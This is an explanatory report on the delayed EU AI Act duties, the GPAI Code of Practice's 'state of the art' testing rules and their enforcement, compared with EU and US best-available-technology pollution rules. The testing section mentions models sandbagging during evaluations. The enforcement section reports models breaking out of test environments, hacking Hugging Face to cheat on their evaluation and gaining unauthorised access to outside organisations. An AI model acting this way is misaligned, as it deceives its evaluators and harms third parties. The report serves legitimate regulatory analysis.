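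Parliament and the Council kept the two final dates and removed the possibility of an earlier start. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a collection of member states' comments, shows why some governments wanted this. Ireland preferred fixed, predictable extensions, which it considered essential for legal certainty. Denmark also supported fixed deadlines, but wanted the Commission's guidance to be available at least six months before the duties began. Finland warned that adding new topics to the legislation, such as further prohibited practices, could push adoption closer to August 2026, even though companies needed to know their obligations well in advance.

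The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records that Parliament adopted amendments in March 2026 and replaced them on 16 June with a text it had agreed with the Council. That text became the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Its preamble attributes the postponement to late standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities. The Regulation keeps a gap between the two dates because the original Act had one. The preamble also calls on the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time, to ensure legal certainty and avoid further delays.

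Fixed dates also removed a conflict of interest. Under the proposal, the Commission would have judged whether its own guidelines and the standards it had requested were good enough to start the countdown to the rules taking effect.

The European Parliament's research service dates the regulation's adoption to 29 May 2026, but the official EU text records Parliament's position of 16 June and the Council's decision of 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, nearly eight months after the Commission proposed it. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the postponed duties would have started. The Council had promised on 13 May to approve the agreed text, so well-informed companies could expect the change. But until late July, a cautious company had to prepare for an August 2026 start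 date that would probably never apply to it.

### Can companies comply without standards?

Supporters of the delay argued that companies could not reasonably meet duties whose technical content had not been settled. In July 2025, executives of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and ASML, called for a two-year pause before key parts of the Act took effect. The Commission's consultations found that standards were missing and that the naming of national authorities and assessors was delayed. The Commission warned that these gaps could significantly raise compliance costs. It estimated that its proposal would save between €297 million and €433 million, though that figure covers the whole package, not only the later dates.

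The strength of this argument depends on the kind of system. Providers of recruitment software can assess their own systems even without harmonised standards. They would have faced legal risk and extra work, but they could have met their duties. Organisations have similarly had to secure personal data under the GDPR since 2018 without a harmonised standard to follow.

The problem is more serious for AI in products such as lifts or toys. Where product law lets manufacturers certify their own products using harmonised standards, the amended AI Act keeps that option only if standards or common specifications cover all the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. If even one requirement is not covered, the manufacturer must use a notified body. If governments have not designated enough notified bodies, a manufacturer could be unable to sell a safe product lawfully.

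Parliament and the Council applied at least one AI rule without waiting for a harmonised standard. The regulation that postponed the high-risk duties also bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company whose system isn't intended for this can still break the ban if such images are a foreseeable result and its safeguards are inadequate. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match state-of-the-art measures and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. No harmonised standard describes those measures, yet the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, just over four months after the regulation entered into force.

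Duties for general-purpose models also began in August 2025 without standards. The European Parliament notes that the Commission had not yet requested any by October 2026. The Commission instead points companies to a code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

### Does the delay reward slow work?

Critics object that postponement rewards the people who caused the delay. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half the members of JTC 21 came from companies or consultancies. Some of those companies will have to follow the standards. If the duties can't begin until the standards are ready, a company with experts on the committee has a reason to let the work drag on.

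This objection applies most directly to the Commission's original proposal, under which a late standard could have delayed the start of the duties, up to a final date. Under fixed dates, committee members gain nothing by drafting slowly unless the legislature postpones the duties again. But the EU postponed the deadline for connected devices and then for AI, so they have some reason to think it might do so again.

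The committee had to start before the law was final and write tests for harms such as discrimination, with which product engineers have little experience. There is no good evidence that anyone on the committee slowed the work deliberately. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work by giving delayed drafts to small groups of experts and letting standards skip the final vote if an earlier one went well. But a small group can more easily leave out consumer organisations and small firms. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent.

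The delay will have effects after 2027 because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin. The amending regulation makes clear that a company that sells a single unit before then can go on selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A recruitment tool launched in 2027 could therefore avoid duties it would have had to meet under the original timetable.

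Companies update most software often, so many of these exemptions may not last long, although companies can argue about which changes are "significant". The exemption also gives a company a reason to leave an old design alone, which is a strange incentive in a law meant to follow the state of the art.

The regulation requires the Commission to request documents that help companies comply with both the AI Act and older product laws. These should build on the harmonised AI standards cited in the Official Journal, but there was only one as of October 2026. A maker of AI-equipped lifts may therefore have to wait for two rounds of standards drafting before August 2028.

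## What does "state of the art" mean for the most capable AI models?

Since August 2025 the AI Act has required companies to manage the systemic risks of their most capable models, although there is no harmonised standard for doing so. They must evaluate these models with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The Act doesn't define that phrase, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, does. Independent experts led the drafting for nine months and took comments from AI companies, civil society and other experts. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

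### Best practice and what lies beyond it

The Code's Safety and Security Chapter, which deals with systemic risks, defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best at any given time. A company can also go beyond the state of the art and use what the chapter calls "more innovative" methods. The Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains the full text.

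Suppose it is best practice among providers to test whether a model can break into computer networks by giving it hacking exercises and a few basic tools. A university group then shows that models solve many more of the exercises with better tools and more computing time. The group's method may be the state of the art before any provider adopts it. Once providers accept it as the best, it becomes best practice, and the state of the art is whatever researchers have developed since.

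Product lawyers use the phrase less strictly. The EU's machinery guide defines it as what is generally available on the market at a reasonable cost, so the university's method would be too new to count. That standard is closer to what the Code calls best practice. The Code's own state of the art is closer to the highest of the three German levels, which follows the latest research. Its definition doesn't mention cost, although the Code's preamble says that a provider's efforts should be proportionate to the risk. A compliance officer used to the machinery rules could easily underestimate what the Code requires.

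For many tasks the Code requires only "appropriate" measures, meaning ones that are suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. These can be best practice, state of the art or more innovative. The preamble adds that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. For example, a company could use an older filter to block requests for help with chemical weapons if it could show that the filter stops them even when users try to get around it. Ruling out a risk conclusively is difficult, so companies probably have less freedom than the word "appropriate" suggests.

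### Where the Code requires the state of the art

| Task | Level the Code requires |
|---|---|
| Safety and security framework (the company's overall plan for managing systemic risks) | At least state of the art |
| Testing the model for dangerous abilities | At least state of the art |
| Drawing out the model's full abilities during tests | At least state of the art |
| Working out how harm could happen, how likely it is and how severe | At least state of the art |
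| Testing whether safeguards work | At least state of the art |
| The safeguards themselves | Appropriate |
| Protection against theft of the model | Appropriate, using listed measures or equivalents |
| Monitoring after release | Appropriate |

A company must therefore use the most advanced methods to find out how dangerous its model is, but it has more choice over what to do about the danger. This makes sense because an up-to-date test can show that an old safeguard still works, while an old test may miss the problem.

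A model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out, so drawing out its abilities is a separate task. Testers have to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model and the tools that customers are likely to connect to it. They can give the model more computing time, write better prompts or retrain it to stop refusing. They also have to guard against sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability during a test.

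These duties change without an announcement from any authority. A company must review its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate. It must also update its report on a model if the case for considering the risks acceptable has weakened materially. The Code gives a material improvement in testing methods as one possible reason. The company should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time". For its most capable models, it must generally send an updated report at least every six months to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

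The Code's duty to protect models against theft can shrink as technology advances. It doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model. Each time a developer releases a stronger downloadable model, the duty stops covering some older models at other companies.

On its web page *GPAI code of practice*, the European Commission says the chapter sets out "concrete" state-of-the-art practices. The chapter is concrete about encryption, for instance, requiring at least 256-bit security for stored models. But for dangerous abilities, it only lists possible kinds of tests, such as question sets and simulated attacks, and leaves the company to choose which tests to run and defend its choice.

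### What a company has to document

The main document is the Model Report, which a company must normally give the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can provide the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report straight away. The full report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. It also includes the relevant test results, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and at least five samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The samples must be chosen at random, which makes it harder for the company to show only reassuring ones.

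The company must also keep track of its key decisions and its reasons for choosing a method, whether it is best practice, state of the art or something newer. The AI Office can ask for this information, but the company doesn't have to keep it all in one place until then. The Code doesn't say what a good justification looks like. A company would be wise to note which published methods it considered and why it rejected them, since it may have to defend its choice after the state of the art has moved on.

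### Measuring a new model against an earlier one

Fully testing a slightly smaller version of a model that a company has already assessed would be wasteful. The Code therefore allows lighter treatment for a "similarly safe or safer" model, which the company compares with a safe reference model separately for each risk.

A reference model must either have gone through the full risk assessment and had its risks judged acceptable, or have been on the market before the chapter was published. If it was assessed, the AI Office must have received the report, but the Code doesn't require the Office to approve it. The company must also know the model in detail, which in practice usually means that the company built it. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

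The new model qualifies if the company foresees no materially different way it could cause the harm and knows of no difference that would materially increase the risk. It also has to score no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The company can ignore minor increases in ability that don't materially raise the risk. A model that clearly advances the frontier will fail this comparison, so the rule mainly helps with smaller and cheaper models.

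If the new model qualifies for a risk, the company doesn't need outside evaluators to test it for that risk before release, and it doesn't have to give them free access afterwards. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly reports and the public summary.

Suppose a company releases Model A in February 2026 after a full assessment, and a cheaper Model B in October. B scores lower than A on the relevant tests, so the company treats B as similarly safe to A for cyberattack risk and does not hire outside evaluators for that risk. On 1 March 2027, researchers publish a way of prompting A to carry out attacks that the company had thought A could not carry out. The company now has reasonable grounds to believe that A's risks are unacceptable, so A loses its status as a reference model.

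The company has until 1 September 2027 to find another safe reference model that B compares well with, or to do all the work it skipped. Six months should be enough. Finding and using outside evaluators could take about eight weeks, if a public call for applicants runs for 20 business days and the tests take another 20.

But the company still has to respond to the danger during the six-month period. If the researchers' technique also works on B, the company has to update B's report within a reasonable time. If B's risks are no longer acceptable, it has to add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model as necessary. The six months apply only to the work that the company could skip because it had compared B with A.

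The rule has two weaknesses. First, models released before the chapter was published can serve as reference models without having gone through the full assessment. Second, a company can ignore minor increases in ability, so each model in a series could be only slightly more capable than its reference while the last is much more capable than the first. The Code requires a safety margin wide enough to cover errors in the comparison, but it doesn't expressly limit how many small increases in a row a company can make.

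### Do AI companies set their own standard?

The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the duties for systemic risk. Best practice is whatever these companies accept as best, so they could keep the standard low by all accepting weak tests. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over, because they partly depend on the companies' own criteria and internal know-how. Companies decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough, which affects the results.

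Because "state of the art" is defined as the forefront of research, a university or a government laboratory can raise the standard even if no company welcomes it. But AI companies employ many of the leading researchers and have the most capable models to study. A company may also prefer not to publish a better test, because publishing it would give the AI Office a reason to ask why the company isn't using that test on all its own models.

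It is also unclear whether a secret method can be the state of the art. In product liability, the European Court of Justice counts only knowledge that was accessible at the time. The Code contains no such condition, but it would be unfair to blame a company for not using a method it could not have known about. If secret methods don't count, though, companies can slow the rise of the standard by not publishing their methods. The AI Office reads reports from all signatories and may learn that one tests much more thoroughly than the others. It can press the others to improve, but because it has to protect commercial secrets, it may be unable to tell them what they are missing.

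The Code partly answers Martino Lena's complaint that companies don't have to disclose their choices as choices. Signatories must keep track of their key decisions and justify them to the AI Office on request. But the public doesn't see most of this, so outside researchers can't easily challenge it.

The company must also have qualified external evaluators test a model before release, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one. The evaluators must be independent of the company in their finances and management. If the company can't find any after a proper search, it may continue without them, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. After release, the company must give external evaluators free access to the model and generally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

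The company still chooses the evaluators. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring their qualifications and independence, and discussed it with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. A public score would make it harder for a company to pick a weak or friendly evaluator. Evaluators who work with several companies can also compare methods across the industry, if their confidentiality agreements allow it.

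### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could only ask companies to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself and require companies to reduce risks. It can fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Refusing a request for information can by itself lead to a fine, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

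The procedural rules for tests and fines took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). A draft of these rules would have let the Commission demand the same access to a model as the company's employees have. The company might also have had to switch off any logging that could show what the Commission was doing, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. Such access would help the Commission check a company's tests instead of relying on the company's description of them.

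The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The requests dealt with cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

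By then the Office had real incidents to investigate. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on their own evaluation (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

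A Commission spokesman said on 11 September that in extreme cases it could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews reported an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Office asked them about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. The AI Act's Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, contributed questions (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

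The Commission appears to have done no more than request information by the end of November 2026. No decision or court ruling has yet addressed what "at least state of the art" requires, so a company that disagrees with the AI Office about a method has no precedent to rely on.

The investigation may also raise the more basic question of whether the Commission has authority over models before their release. Lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that the Act's exemption for research prevents the Commission from regulating testing. The voluntary Code covers a model's whole life, including development before release, but it probably can't give the Commission powers that it lacks under the Act. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could judge how a company tests a model that it sells, but might be unable to act when a model escapes from a laboratory before release.

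Staffing limits how closely the Office can examine the companies' methods. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the new powers took effect, Stan reports. Pisonero Hernández writes in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in June. The chairs of the drafting group had called for 100 in the safety unit alone, with better pay for technical experts. To help fill the gap, the Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser and opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An employee who knows that a company is using weaker tests than it could may be the Office's best source on secret methods.

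### Keeping the Code itself up to date

The state of the art can advance without any change to the Code, but other parts of the Code stay fixed until they are amended. The Code names four risks that every company must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Under the Code, companies should also protect their models against outside attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. As AI tools improve, such a group can do more damage with the same money.

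The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) already included recommendations to the AI Office on reviewing and adapting the Code. When the final version came out in July, the chairs of the safety chapter asked the Commission to publish an updating mechanism alongside it. They also wanted the 10^25 threshold revised. They proposed regular reviews, such as every two years, so that companies would know when to expect changes. The reviews would involve independent experts and others with an interest in the Code, but could be less thorough than the original drafting. In very rare and exceptional cases, the Commission could make emergency updates that took effect immediately. The AI Office would also give continuous guidance on how to comply as the technology changed.

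A two-year cycle would put the first review in July 2027, which is slow compared with the growth in models' abilities. But the open-ended duties would keep changing between reviews, so reviews mainly need to be frequent enough to keep the fixed parts, such as the list of risks, up to date. An emergency update would leave companies no time to prepare, so the chairs wanted it only for exceptional cases.

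There is no clear public sign that the Commission has adopted the two-year cycle or the emergency procedure. It has done more to provide guidance. Companies that have signed the Code discuss particular measures with the AI Office in a taskforce, which met for the fourth time in July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). In January 2027 the Office will hold a workshop on the state of the art in embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators work inside an AI company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites proposals from people who have done such work and says the workshop will also draw on AI companies' views.

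Such workshops let the AI Office help identify the state of the art before it has to judge a company against it, and they give companies some warning of what the Office is likely to expect. But they don't set binding rules. The AI Office says its views on evaluators may change as the field develops, so a company that follows those views today can't be sure that doing so will be enough for its next model.

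## How do best-available-technology rules work, and how often are they updated?

For each major industry, the European Commission publishes the best available techniques (BAT) for preventing pollution, along with the emission levels that plants reach when they use them. National authorities turn these levels into limits in each plant's permit. A foundry in the EU can therefore look up what it must do, whereas an AI company has to work out for itself what the state of the art requires, without knowing whether the AI Office will agree. But the evidence behind BAT limits is old by the time they apply. The limits that existing foundries must meet by December 2028 rest on data that experts collected from foundries in 2020.

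The Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 set up this system. It covers about 52,000 installations, including power stations, refineries, steelworks and large pig farms, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of the Industrial Emissions Directive (IED)* (2020).

### What "best", "available" and "techniques" mean

The directive, as reproduced in FAOLEX, a United Nations database of environmental law, describes BAT as the "most effective and advanced stage" in the development of an industry's activities. *Commission Implementing Decision of 10 February 2012*, the European Commission's guidance for experts on identifying BAT, repeats the legal meaning of each word in the term.

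"Best" refers to the environment as a whole, so a filter that removes dust from the air but leaves a lot of poisonous sludge may rank below one that catches slightly less dust but leaves less sludge. A technique is "available" if the industry can afford it and the operator can reasonably obtain it, even if nobody in the operator's country makes or uses it. "Techniques" include how a plant is run as well as its equipment, so a better way of sealing a furnace can count as much as a new machine.

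Cost is part of the definition, but the experts seldom calculate it. If companies in a competitive market already use a technique, the experts assume the industry can afford it. Half of the industry representatives who answered a survey for the 2020 evaluation said reviews rarely or never adequately considered costs. Yet industry had generally supplied little cost data, partly to protect business secrets.

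### From measurements to a permit

A Commission bureau in Seville organises the reviews. For each industry, it convenes a technical working group of experts from governments, companies, environmental organisations and the Commission. The group agrees which pollutants matter most, then collects data on emissions and techniques from a set of reference plants. The bureau plots the plants' emissions of each pollutant and marks the techniques each plant uses, so the group can see what the cleanest plants have in common. The bureau then writes a draft, and the group comments on it and settles the remaining disagreements at a final meeting. More than 130 experts attended the five-day final meeting on ceramics in February 2026 (European Commission, 2026).

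The result is a reference document, or BREF, which describes the industry and the techniques the group considered. Only its BAT conclusions are binding. They become law when the Commission adopts them as a separate decision, after a forum of governments, industry and environmental groups has given its opinion and a committee of member states has voted. For many pollutants, the conclusions give a range of emission levels because the same technique works better in some plants than in others.

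Suppose the range for an industry is 2 to 10 milligrams of dust per cubic metre of exhaust gas. The permitting authority must set a plant's limit no higher than 10 for normal operation, but it can't tell the plant which filter to buy. Authorities must update the permits of existing plants within four years of the conclusions' publication, and the plants must comply by the same deadline. An earlier directive on industrial pollution also relied on reference documents, but they weren't binding, and authorities often issued permits that departed from them.

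An authority may still grant a derogation that lets a plant exceed the range. The authority has to show that meeting the range would cost disproportionately more than the environmental benefit is worth, because of the plant's location, local environment or technical characteristics. A company can't get a derogation merely because it is short of money. The European Commission found that 15 member states had granted derogations to 82 of about 780 iron, steel and glass installations, just over 10%. It did not know whether all the derogations were justified.

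### Which end of the range applies?

Authorities used to be free to set any limit within the range, and most chose the most lenient one. In a sample of permits from certain industries, the 2020 evaluation found that only about 15% of limits were stricter than the lenient end of the range. Some governments had written the lenient end into national rules or guidance. Most of the new limits were still stricter than the plants' previous ones, but a limit at the lenient end requires a plant only to match the weakest performance that the experts accepted as BAT.

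The EU changed this with Directive 2024/1785. According to its preamble, the old practice discouraged companies that do better than required. The authority must now set the strictest limit the plant can achieve with BAT, and the operator must analyse whether it can meet the strictest end of the range. If a foundry in the example shows that it can't get below 5 milligrams with any technique that suits its furnace, the permit should set the limit at 5, rather than the 10 it would probably have set under the old practice.

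This makes limits stricter but harder to predict. Previously, an operator could find its likely limit in the Official Journal as soon as the conclusions appeared. Now the limit depends on a feasibility study and on how much the local authority trusts it. The operator has a reason to be pessimistic in that study, and it knows the plant better than the authority does.

The directive made several smaller changes. The definition of "best" now expressly includes human health and climate protection. Authorities must reconsider each derogation at least every four years, and the Commission must provide a standard method for comparing costs with benefits. A plant replacing its main process with a much cleaner one can have up to eight years to comply instead of four. For the most serious breaches, national law must allow fines of at least 3% of a company's annual turnover in the EU.

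Member states had until 1 July 2026 to put these changes into national law. *Bruselas abre expediente a los 27 por retrasar las normas de emisiones* (Sandra M.G., 2026) reported in September that the Commission had opened proceedings against all 27 for missing the deadline. Many existing plants won't be affected for years anyway. Naturvårdsverket, Sweden's environmental protection agency, gives the example of a refinery whose BAT conclusions date from 2014. The duty to consider the whole range will apply to it four years after the Commission publishes new conclusions for refineries, and the Commission hasn't started that review.

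### Calculating a limit from the best performers

In the United States, Congress has replaced some of this expert judgment with a formula. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit toxic air pollutants according to the danger they posed to health. The agency found this so difficult that it regulated only seven pollutants in twenty years. In 1990 Congress rewrote section 112 to base the limits on what the cleanest plants were already achieving.

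For each category of plant, the EPA calculates a minimum level of strictness, called the floor. In a category with 30 or more existing plants, the floor is the average emission level achieved by the best-performing 12% of those for which the agency has data. In a smaller category, it is the average of the best five. A new plant has to match the best-controlled similar plant. The EPA may not loosen the floor because of cost. It must set a stricter standard than the floor if plants can achieve one, but it has to consider cost when making that decision.

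Take an invented category of 40 plants. Twelve percent of 40 is 4.8, which the EPA would round up to 5. The five cleanest plants emit 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 milligrams per cubic metre, and the other 35 emit between 8 and 60. The floor is

(2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) ÷ 5 = 4 milligrams.

Only three plants already meet the limit, so the other 37 have to reduce their emissions, including two of the five that the agency used to calculate it.

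Now suppose that, before the EPA does its calculation, three plants from the middle of the category install a better filter. Their emissions fall from 10, 14 and 20 milligrams to 2, 2 and 3. The five cleanest plants in the category now emit 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the floor becomes

(2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3) ÷ 5 = 2.4 milligrams.

Three companies have tightened the floor by 40% for everybody. If the 20 dirtiest plants had halved their emissions instead, the air would have improved far more, but the floor would have stayed at 4 unless one of them joined the best five.

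Actual limits are usually looser than this arithmetic suggests. A plant that emits 4 milligrams on average will emit more on some days, so the EPA adds a statistical allowance for variation. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted this method in 2016. The Act also excludes from the calculation any plant that reached a very low emission level only shortly before the rule. Without that exclusion, one company's new equipment could almost immediately change what its competitors are required to do.

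The floor also doesn't update automatically. The Act requires the EPA to review each standard at least every eight years and revise it as necessary, taking account of new practices and technology. But the same court held in *Association of Battery Recyclers v. EPA* (2013) that the agency doesn't have to recalculate the floor in these reviews. In the example, the improvement from 4 to 2.4 would be evidence for a stricter limit, but the EPA could weigh that evidence against the cost.

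The formula leaves less room for bargaining than a European working group does, and a company with the same data could check the agency's calculation. But the formula needs many comparable plants. If only 5 to 15 companies have systemic-risk duties under the AI Act, the average of the best five would include at least a third of them, and possibly all.

### How long a European update takes

In its 2012 guidance, the Commission expected a review to take 24 to 39 months, but there was already evidence that this was optimistic. An early record from LAI, the joint working group of Germany's federal and state authorities on emission control, covers nine revisions, all of which had taken or would take about five years or more. LAI expected the revisions for paper mills and non-ferrous metals to take at least six years.

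Later reviews were no quicker. Naturvårdsverket's *Tabell över vad som hände/händer när i arbetet med BREF- och BAT-slutsatsdokumenten* (2025) gives the date of each step for nine sets of conclusions published between 2018 and 2024. The median time from convening the working group to publication was six years, with a range from five years and two months for waste treatment to seven years for processing iron and steel into products such as wire. The pandemic delayed most of the reviews then in progress, but the three finished before it began still took between five and six years.

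The Cast Metals Federation (2019), a British trade association, noted that the previous foundry document had taken a long time and that the Commission had drawn up new guidelines to speed up the review. The working group had existed since July 2018.

| Step | Planned, months from start | Foundries, months from start |
|---|---|---|
| First meeting | 5 | 14 |
| End of data collection | 11 | 27 |
| First draft | 15 to 17 | 43 |
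| Final meeting | 20 to 25 | 59 |

The conclusions appeared in the Official Journal in December 2024, 18 months after the final meeting. The group took about twice as long as planned at almost every stage, so no single bottleneck explains the delay. According to the 2020 evaluation, the work is intensive and the bureau handles six to eight reviews at a time.

Existing plants have four years to comply after a review's conclusions are published. Across the nine sets of conclusions, publication came between 3 years 6 months and 4 years 8 months after data collection ended. With the four years for permits added, the lag from the end of data collection to the compliance deadline is between 7 years 6 months and 8 years 8 months. Measured from the start of the review, the lag is between 9 and 11 years.

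The data then keep ageing until new limits replace the old ones. Suppose the Commission publishes conclusions based on four-year-old data and publishes the next set eight years later, as the directive intends. The first set binds existing plants from four to twelve years after publication, so its data are eight years old when the limits take effect and sixteen years old when the next limits replace them.

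The Commission often misses the eight-year target as well. The current conclusions for glass and steel are from 2012, according to the European Commission's list, *BAT reference documents*. The document on industrial cooling systems is from 2001 and has no binding conclusions. The European Commission (2026) announced that the steel review had started on 6 March 2026. If the new conclusions appear four years later, existing steelworks will have until 2034 to meet them, 22 years after the current ones came out.

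Two other reviews are closer to completion. The European Commission's *Ceramic Manufacturing Industry* gives April 2026 as the date of the final draft that will replace the 2007 document. In the review of the 2006 document on the surface treatment of metals and plastics, the European Commission (2026) scheduled the final meeting for the end of September 2026.

### Can the EU speed this up?

Directive 2024/1785 puts the eight-year cycle in a binding article, whereas the 2010 directive mentioned it only in the preamble. It also limits the exchange of information for each document to four years. On 13 July 2026, a committee of member states backed revised guidance for the reviews (European Commission, 2026). The guidance allows the Commission to revise a document in part, according to Europalov's *Industriutslippsdirektivet (IED)* (2026), a Norwegian summary. This could help a good deal, since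 a working group could update the limits for one pollutant without reopening hundreds of pages on the rest of the industry.

The four-year cap will probably help less. Four of the nine reviews in the Swedish table took four years or less from convening the group to the final meeting. Opinions, votes and publication then took another one to two years, which the cap may not cover. With four more years for permits, a review that stays within the cap could still take nine or ten years to affect existing plants.

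There is also little pressure from industry to go faster. In most groups in the 2020 evaluation, just over half of respondents thought reviews were about the right length. Among those who disagreed, governments and environmental groups tended to find reviews too long, while companies tended to find them too short. EEB's *Proposals for an EU BREF Process fit for the 2050 goals* (2024), from a federation of environmental organisations, calls for a more forward-looking way of choosing BAT, because permits have to lead towards the EU's climate and pollution targets for 2050. A limit that anticipates better techniques would be less outdated when it takes effect, but experts would have less evidence that plants can meet it.

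Slow revision has the advantage of giving businesses early warning. A foundry could have seen the first draft in February 2022, almost seven years before it has to comply, which is useful when furnaces last for decades. The Commission gave farmers similar notice when it adopted rules for large pig and poultry farms on 8 October 2026. The rules will take effect between 2030 and 2032, depending on farm size, according to The Brussels Times' *EU cracks down on farm emissions, targeting major livestock producers by 2032* (2026).

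The same timetable would be too slow for AI regulators. If the length of software task that AI models can complete kept doubling at the rate METR measured, it would double 25 times in seven and a half years, the shortest lag in the Swedish table. A dust filter still works after seven years, but regulators would learn very little about models that far ahead from a test written for today's models.

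### How long American updates take

The Clean Water Act of 1972 also requires limits based on the best available technology that is "economically achievable" for an industry. The act requires the EPA to review the limits regularly and revise them if appropriate. The agency set limits for the wastewater of steam-driven power plants in 1982 and next revised them in 2015. By then it estimated that these plants accounted for about 30% of the toxic pollutants that regulated industries discharged into American surface waters. Many of the plants still relied on settling ponds, in which solids sink to the bottom but dissolved metals such as arsenic and selenium stay in the water.

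The 2015 rule required modern treatment for several kinds of wastewater but kept the ponds for two others: "legacy" wastewater, which plants had produced before the new limits applied to them, and leachate, the liquid that seeps out of coal ash landfills and ponds. Environmental groups challenged both choices, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck them down in *Southwestern Electric Power v. EPA* (2019).

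Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan pointed out that 1982 was also the year of the first CD player and the Commodore 64 home computer. He wrote that choosing ponds as the best technology in 2015 was like Apple unveiling a new iMac that turned out to be a Commodore 64. The EPA had rejected ponds for the other waste streams because they removed dissolved metals poorly. It said it lacked data on better treatment for legacy wastewater, but the court did not accept this as a reason to call an outdated method the best available. For leachate, the court found that the agency had in effect applied an older, weaker standard in the Act.

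The judgment shows that a court can hold an agency to the word "best", but it did not produce new limits. The EPA changed other parts of the 2015 rule in 2020, relaxing some of them, and did not replace the rejected limits until 2024. The 2024 rule required plants to stop discharging several kinds of wastewater, mostly by the end of 2029. In late 2025, under President Trump, the agency moved to postpone those deadlines to the end of 2034, 52 years after it wrote the 1982 limits.

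The EPA has also missed the deadline for many of its eight-year reviews of standards for toxic air pollutants. For example, in December 2006 it reviewed its standards for plants that make synthetic organic chemicals, so the next review was due by the end of 2014. It finished that review in spring 2024, more than nine years late. In 2017, in one of several cases over late reviews, a federal court in Washington ordered the agency to complete overdue reviews for about twenty categories of plant.

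Even then, not every plant had to meet the new standards on time. In July 2025 President Trump exempted dozens of chemical plants for two years beyond the compliance dates. The Clean Air Act allows such exemptions if the necessary technology isn't available and the exemption is in the interest of national security. The EPA had concluded a year earlier, however, that plants could meet the standards. Requirements due in July 2026 will therefore apply to the exempted plants in 2028 at the earliest.

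When the EPA misses a review deadline, the old limit stays in force until somebody sues and wins. Companies that benefit from the old limit lose nothing from the delay. A deadline for an agency is therefore much weaker than one for a company, which faces a fine if it is late.

### Are uniform technology standards worth their cost?

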